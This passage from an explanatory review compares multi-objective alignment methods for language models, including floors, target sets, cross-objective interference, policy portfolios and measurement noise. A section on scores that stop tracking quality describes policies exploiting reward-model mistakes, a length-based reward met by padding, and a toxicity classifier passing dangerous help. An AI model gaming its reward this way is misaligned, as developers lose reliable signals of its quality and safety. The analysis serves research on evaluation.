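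The multipliers therefore act as weights, but the floors determine their values. A floor that the model would meet anyway gets a multiplier of zero, and a floor that it would otherwise miss gets a multiplier just large enough for the model to meet it.

Suppose "Sure" and "Sorry" are equally likely under the starting model. "Sure" leads to expected scores of 80 for helpfulness and 50 for harmlessness, and "Sorry" leads to 50 and 80. With β = 10 and no floor, the formula gives "Sure" a probability of 95 per cent, so expected harmlessness is about 51. To meet a floor of 62 on expected harmlessness, "Sorry" needs a probability of 40 per cent, which the formula gives when λ is about 0.86.

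Finding the exact multipliers for every word would take too long, so SITAlign considers only ten candidate words and estimates each Qᵢ by sampling ways to finish the reply. It then finds approximate multipliers by solving a quadratic approximation of the problem in one step. The paper's error bounds apply to a combined measure of the main reward and the floors, so they don't guarantee that the result meets each floor.

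Part of the evidence for floors comes from a test of harmlessness. The researchers generated 20 replies to each prompt with Zephyr-7B-β, an open model, and scored them with a reward model whose scores ran from −36 to 0. They sorted the replies into six equal score ranges and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the replies scoring at least −12 to be harmless. The researchers concluded that replies need only meet a threshold, rather than reach the highest possible score.

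This supports a floor on the scores of single replies, whereas SITAlign's floor applies to an expected score. If two thirds of the replies scored 0 and the rest got the worst possible score, −36, the average would still be −12. SITAlign reapplies the floor at each word, which should make such extremes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

In the main experiment, SITAlign maximised helpfulness on prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, with a harmlessness floor of −12. At that floor, its replies won or tied against the starting model's on harmlessness half the time, as judged by GPT-4. SITAlign's win-or-tie rate on helpfulness was 22.3 percentage points higher than MOD's. In a similar test with a floor on humour, its lead was about 10 points.

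MOD scored higher than SITAlign on the objectives that had floors, so part of SITAlign's lead comes from choosing a different trade-off. A fairer test would adjust MOD's weights until it also reached 50 per cent on harmlessness. SITAlign has a clearer advantage in practical use, because the developer sets the floor and the method finds the weights.

Floors can also conflict or be impossible to meet. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025), which presents a method for allocating resources such as public health calls, avoids this by treating a manager's preference as another objective. The manager describes the preference in words, and a language model turns it into an extra reward. An achievement function also avoids the problem, because its target levels need not be reachable.

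### Moving towards a target set

Xiong and Singh state the target for all objectives together. If zᵢ is the expected score on objective i, their target set contains all score vectors with no negative entries for which

(Σᵢ αᵢzᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≥ c, with p ≤ 1.

The number c is the required level, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1, the left side is a weighted average. As p approaches −∞, the left side approaches the lowest score, so every objective must reach c. With equal weights, B's average is 64.1 at p = 0.5, which is higher than C's 62, but at p = −1 it drops to 61.5, which is lower than C's.

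Their algorithm is designed to bring the expected scores, after a penalty for moving far from the original model, as close as possible to this set. In each round, it finds the nearest point in the set, uses the direction towards that point as the weights, and finds a policy for those weights. Misra and colleagues' heat-pump controller uses the same principle.

In the practical version, MOD finds the policy in each round, so no training is needed once the specialists exist. The researchers ran seven rounds and estimated the scores from 100 samples. The table gives the distances from the target set for harmlessness and helpfulness, with p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, where lower is better.

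| αᵢ | Xiong and Singh | Merged | MOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | **0.229** | 0.971 | 0.808 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | **0.051** | 0.666 | 0.079 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | **0.015** | 0.078 | 0.103 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | **0.067** | 0.707 | 0.800 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | **0.184** | 1.153 | 1.137 |

The advantage was smaller for harmlessness and humour, where the new method and MOD were within 0.006 of each other in three of the five settings. The comparison also favours the new method, because merging and MOD used the αᵢ as ordinary weights and didn't aim at the target. The practical version averages its weights over the rounds and passes them to MOD, so a developer who already knew those weights could get the same result from MOD alone. Like SITAlign, the method contributes a way to find weights that suit the stated level.

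As with the heat-pump controller, a policy gets no reward for improving further once it is inside the target set. Xiong and Singh point out that setting c to the highest attainable value turns the problem back into maximisation. They also show that when all m objectives must reach c and c is off by δ, the policy's lowest score is at most (√m + 1)δ below the best possible lowest score. With two objectives and an error of 5 points, the loss is at most about 12 points.

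The framework also allows for several groups, each with its own target set. The target can then be the region where all the sets overlap, which Xiong and Singh call consensus. Suppose one group wants at least 70 for helpfulness and another wants at least 70 for harmlessness. The overlap is every point that scores at least 70 on both, and C is the closest of the six assistants, at a distance of 11.3. Such sets always overlap, because a set that contains a point also contains every point that improves on it, but there may be no achievable policy in the overlap.

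Alternatively, the algorithm can minimise a combination of the groups' squared distances. A parameter q sets how much the worst-served group counts, and the proven convergence rate is slower when q is larger. Either way, a group can shift the result in its favour by demanding more than it wants. Wierzbicki's group procedure had the same weakness.

### Objectives that decline during training

A model that reaches a level early in training may not stay there. Lu and Jiang trained small models on maths problems with three rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. When the rewards had fixed equal weights, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base's accuracy peaked at about 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, while its replies shrank from 989 tokens (words or parts of words) to 113. Training for accuracy alone gave a final accuracy of 0.535, so most of the decline came from combining the objectives.

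Training a model on a combined score can make some objectives worse, which Lu and Jiang call cross-objective interference. They explain it with a covariance rule: for a small training step, an objective improves if replies with a high combined score also tend to score well on that objective. Suppose replies are scored 0 or 1 on accuracy, concision and clarity, with equal weights, and a model gives long and short replies equally often. Long replies are accurate but neither concise nor clear, while short ones are concise and clear but inaccurate. Short replies then have a combined score of 2/3 and long ones 1/3, so training makes short replies more common and accuracy falls.

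The rule covers only one step at a time and missed some of the declines, including the fall in accuracy on the maths problems. Interference also depended on the model. The 30 training runs on these problems covered ten methods and three models. Interference occurred in 19 runs, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most methods improved all three objectives together.

Methods based on the largest shortfall had mixed results. On the maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the smooth Chebyshev method reached a final accuracy of 0.44, slightly above the 0.42 for COVER, Lu and Jiang's own method, but its replies were three to four times as long. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, its replies collapsed to one token. The table shows six of the ten methods. Its last two columns are again the author's calculation, for a reference point of 0.7 on each objective.

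| Method | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness | Total | Achievement value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 | 2.312 | −0.005 |
| Dynamic weights | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 | 2.324 | 0.009 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 | 2.333 | **0.016** |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 | **2.500** | −0.155 |
| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 | 2.073 | −0.118 |
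| Smooth Chebyshev | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 | 1.241 | −0.709 |

A function that depends mainly on the largest shortfall should not favour a model with zero helpfulness. The result may be due to Lu and Jiang's set-up, which scores each reply separately. A long reply can score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for conciseness, while a one-word reply can score roughly 0 and 1, so their largest shortfalls are about the same. The package-delivery example had the same problem. Applying the function to the model's average scores removes it.

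The Lagrangian method uses floors, or minimum scores, but the trained model scored only 0.582 for conciseness, well below the floor of 0.85. A developer who trains with floors therefore still has to check the finished model against them.

COVER raises an objective's weight when that objective's covariance falls below a target. On the maths problems, its most demanding setting reduced the fall in accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101, with some loss of conciseness. It slowed gradual declines but could not stop a sudden collapse on a summarisation task. A developer can also save copies of the model throughout training and include them as candidates. If accuracy peaks early, an earlier copy may suit the reference point better than the final model, and scoring it requires no extra training.

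### A short menu of policies

PALM, an algorithm by Kim, Moondra and colleagues, searches for a small portfolio of policies such that, for any set of weights on the objectives, at least one policy is close to the best possible. It starts with a grid of weights, trains policies only where the existing ones may not be good enough, and then removes any that are redundant.

The saving comes from estimating the best possible total before training. The best total is a convex function of the weights, so a straight line between two known values is an upper limit on the best totals between them. Suppose the developer has trained three of the six assistants: E for harmlessness alone, A for helpfulness alone and B for equal weights. The best totals at those settings are 95, 95 and 65. At any weights in between, the highest total among the three is at most 6.4 points below the upper limit, so a developer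 who accepts a loss of 7 points can stop with these three.

In the experiments, the largest reported portfolios contained three to six policies. For one task with four objectives, the grid had 14,911 sets of weights, but PALM used 11 or 12 training runs and kept five policies. Its portfolios were generally closer to the best totals than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights. On one prompt, a policy with equal weights gave almost the same answer as one trained for a single objective, so it added little to the evenly spaced portfolio.

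A short menu suits someone who cannot name good weights in advance, because they can compare actual replies. But the guarantee covers only preferences that a weighted sum can express. The portfolio of A, B and E meets the guarantee with a tolerance of 7, yet a developer who wants (70, 70) would have to settle for B, because no weights would have led PALM to train C. A developer who has target levels in mind would benefit from adding policies aimed at a few reference points.

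### When the leading scores are too close to call

Small differences between average scores may be due to chance. On IFEval, COVER's achievement value is 0.007 above that of dynamic weights. Both methods' scores for following instructions varied by about 0.02 across three training runs, so the results don't show which is better for this reference point. They do rule out MGDA, which equal weights would select, because its score for following instructions is 0.16 below the requested level.

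Noise also affects balanced options more. Suppose the six assistants' scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. For the reference point (70, 70), C's true shortfalls are 8 and 8, but the larger of its two measured shortfalls averages about 9.7. B's measured shortfall on harmlessness still averages 20, and its shortfall on helpfulness is always much smaller. C remains well ahead here, but a bias of 1.7 points could reverse the ranking of two closer options.

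A weighted sum is also noisy, but its errors average out instead of biasing the result. More testing helps both methods, since scoring four times as many replies halves the random error in a model's average score. The developer should also retest the leading candidates on new prompts, because the highest of 23 noisy scores is probably too high.

### Scores that stop tracking quality

More testing can't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. In Lu and Jiang's IFEval experiment, helpfulness is the number of words divided by 150, with a maximum of 1. They chose this measure because earlier research had found that most gains in helpfulness rewards came from longer replies. MGDA's score of 1.000 therefore shows only that its replies reached 150 words. In their safety experiment, a classifier gave the model 0.999 for harmlessness before any training, because the classifier detects toxic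 language and not dangerous help. A developer who required 0.99 could not have learned from the model's passing score whether it gave dangerous help.

Even a reasonable reward model may track quality only up to some level, after which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. To address this, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) proposed constrained training, which caps the reward at about that level. Lu and Jiang's 150-word limit is similarly meant to reward developed answers but not padding.

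This is an objection to Wierzbicki's rule that the function should keep rewarding improvement after the levels are met. An achievement function can cap a score by treating any value above the cap as equal to it. Suppose the helpfulness scores of the six assistants are unreliable above 75 and are capped there. A and B then both count as 75, and the method still selects B for the reference point (85, 40). The cap also shows that a reference level of 85 is higher than the score can reliably measure. With the same cap, a weighted sum with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness would select B instead of A.

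Floors alone don't prevent over-optimisation. SITAlign puts no cap on its main reward, which could still rise without the responses improving. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces this problem.

### Averages and rare failures

An assistant that averages 80 for harmlessness might score 80.8 on 99 of every 100 replies and zero on the other. If the developer supplies only averages, neither an achievement function nor a weighted sum distinguishes this assistant from one that always scores 80.

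The developer can make severe failures a separate objective with its own level. For example, they might set a level of at most one reply in a thousand scoring below 20 for harmlessness. If no amount of helpfulness would justify missing that level, it should be a fixed requirement and not an aspiration. The developer could also use the score of the worst one per cent of replies as an objective.

Rare failures take many tests to measure. If a developer finds no failures in 200 independent replies, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 replies without a failure. MOD's safety experiments used 200 prompts, which is enough to compare averages but not to find failures this rare. Ordinary prompts may also miss failures that a determined user could provoke, so the developer needs to test deliberate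 attacks too.

### Setting the levels

Someone still has to decide what level is enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* describes this as fairly easy in practice and suggests using GPT-4's judgements, refined with human feedback where available. Xiong and Singh let people provide c or choose it by tuning. Both approaches still require a value judgement. Accepting −12 because 90 per cent of such replies are harmless means accepting that up to 10 per cent are not, and whether that is tolerable depends on what those replies contain.

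Levels, unlike weights, also depend on the arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores. Reward models learn from comparisons, so only differences between their scores are meaningful. Adding 5 to every harmlessness score would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged, and any weighted sum would still select the same model, but a floor of −12 would become much easier to meet. A developer who retrains or replaces the reward model therefore has to set the level again.

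When the reward model changes, developers can reset the target level using a fixed collection of replies that people have already judged. They score the collection again and move the level to the point that separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. People who know nothing about reward models can read the replies near that point and object if the level is too low. Developers can also use the current assistant as the reference point, so that a new version has to be at least as harmless as the one it replaces.
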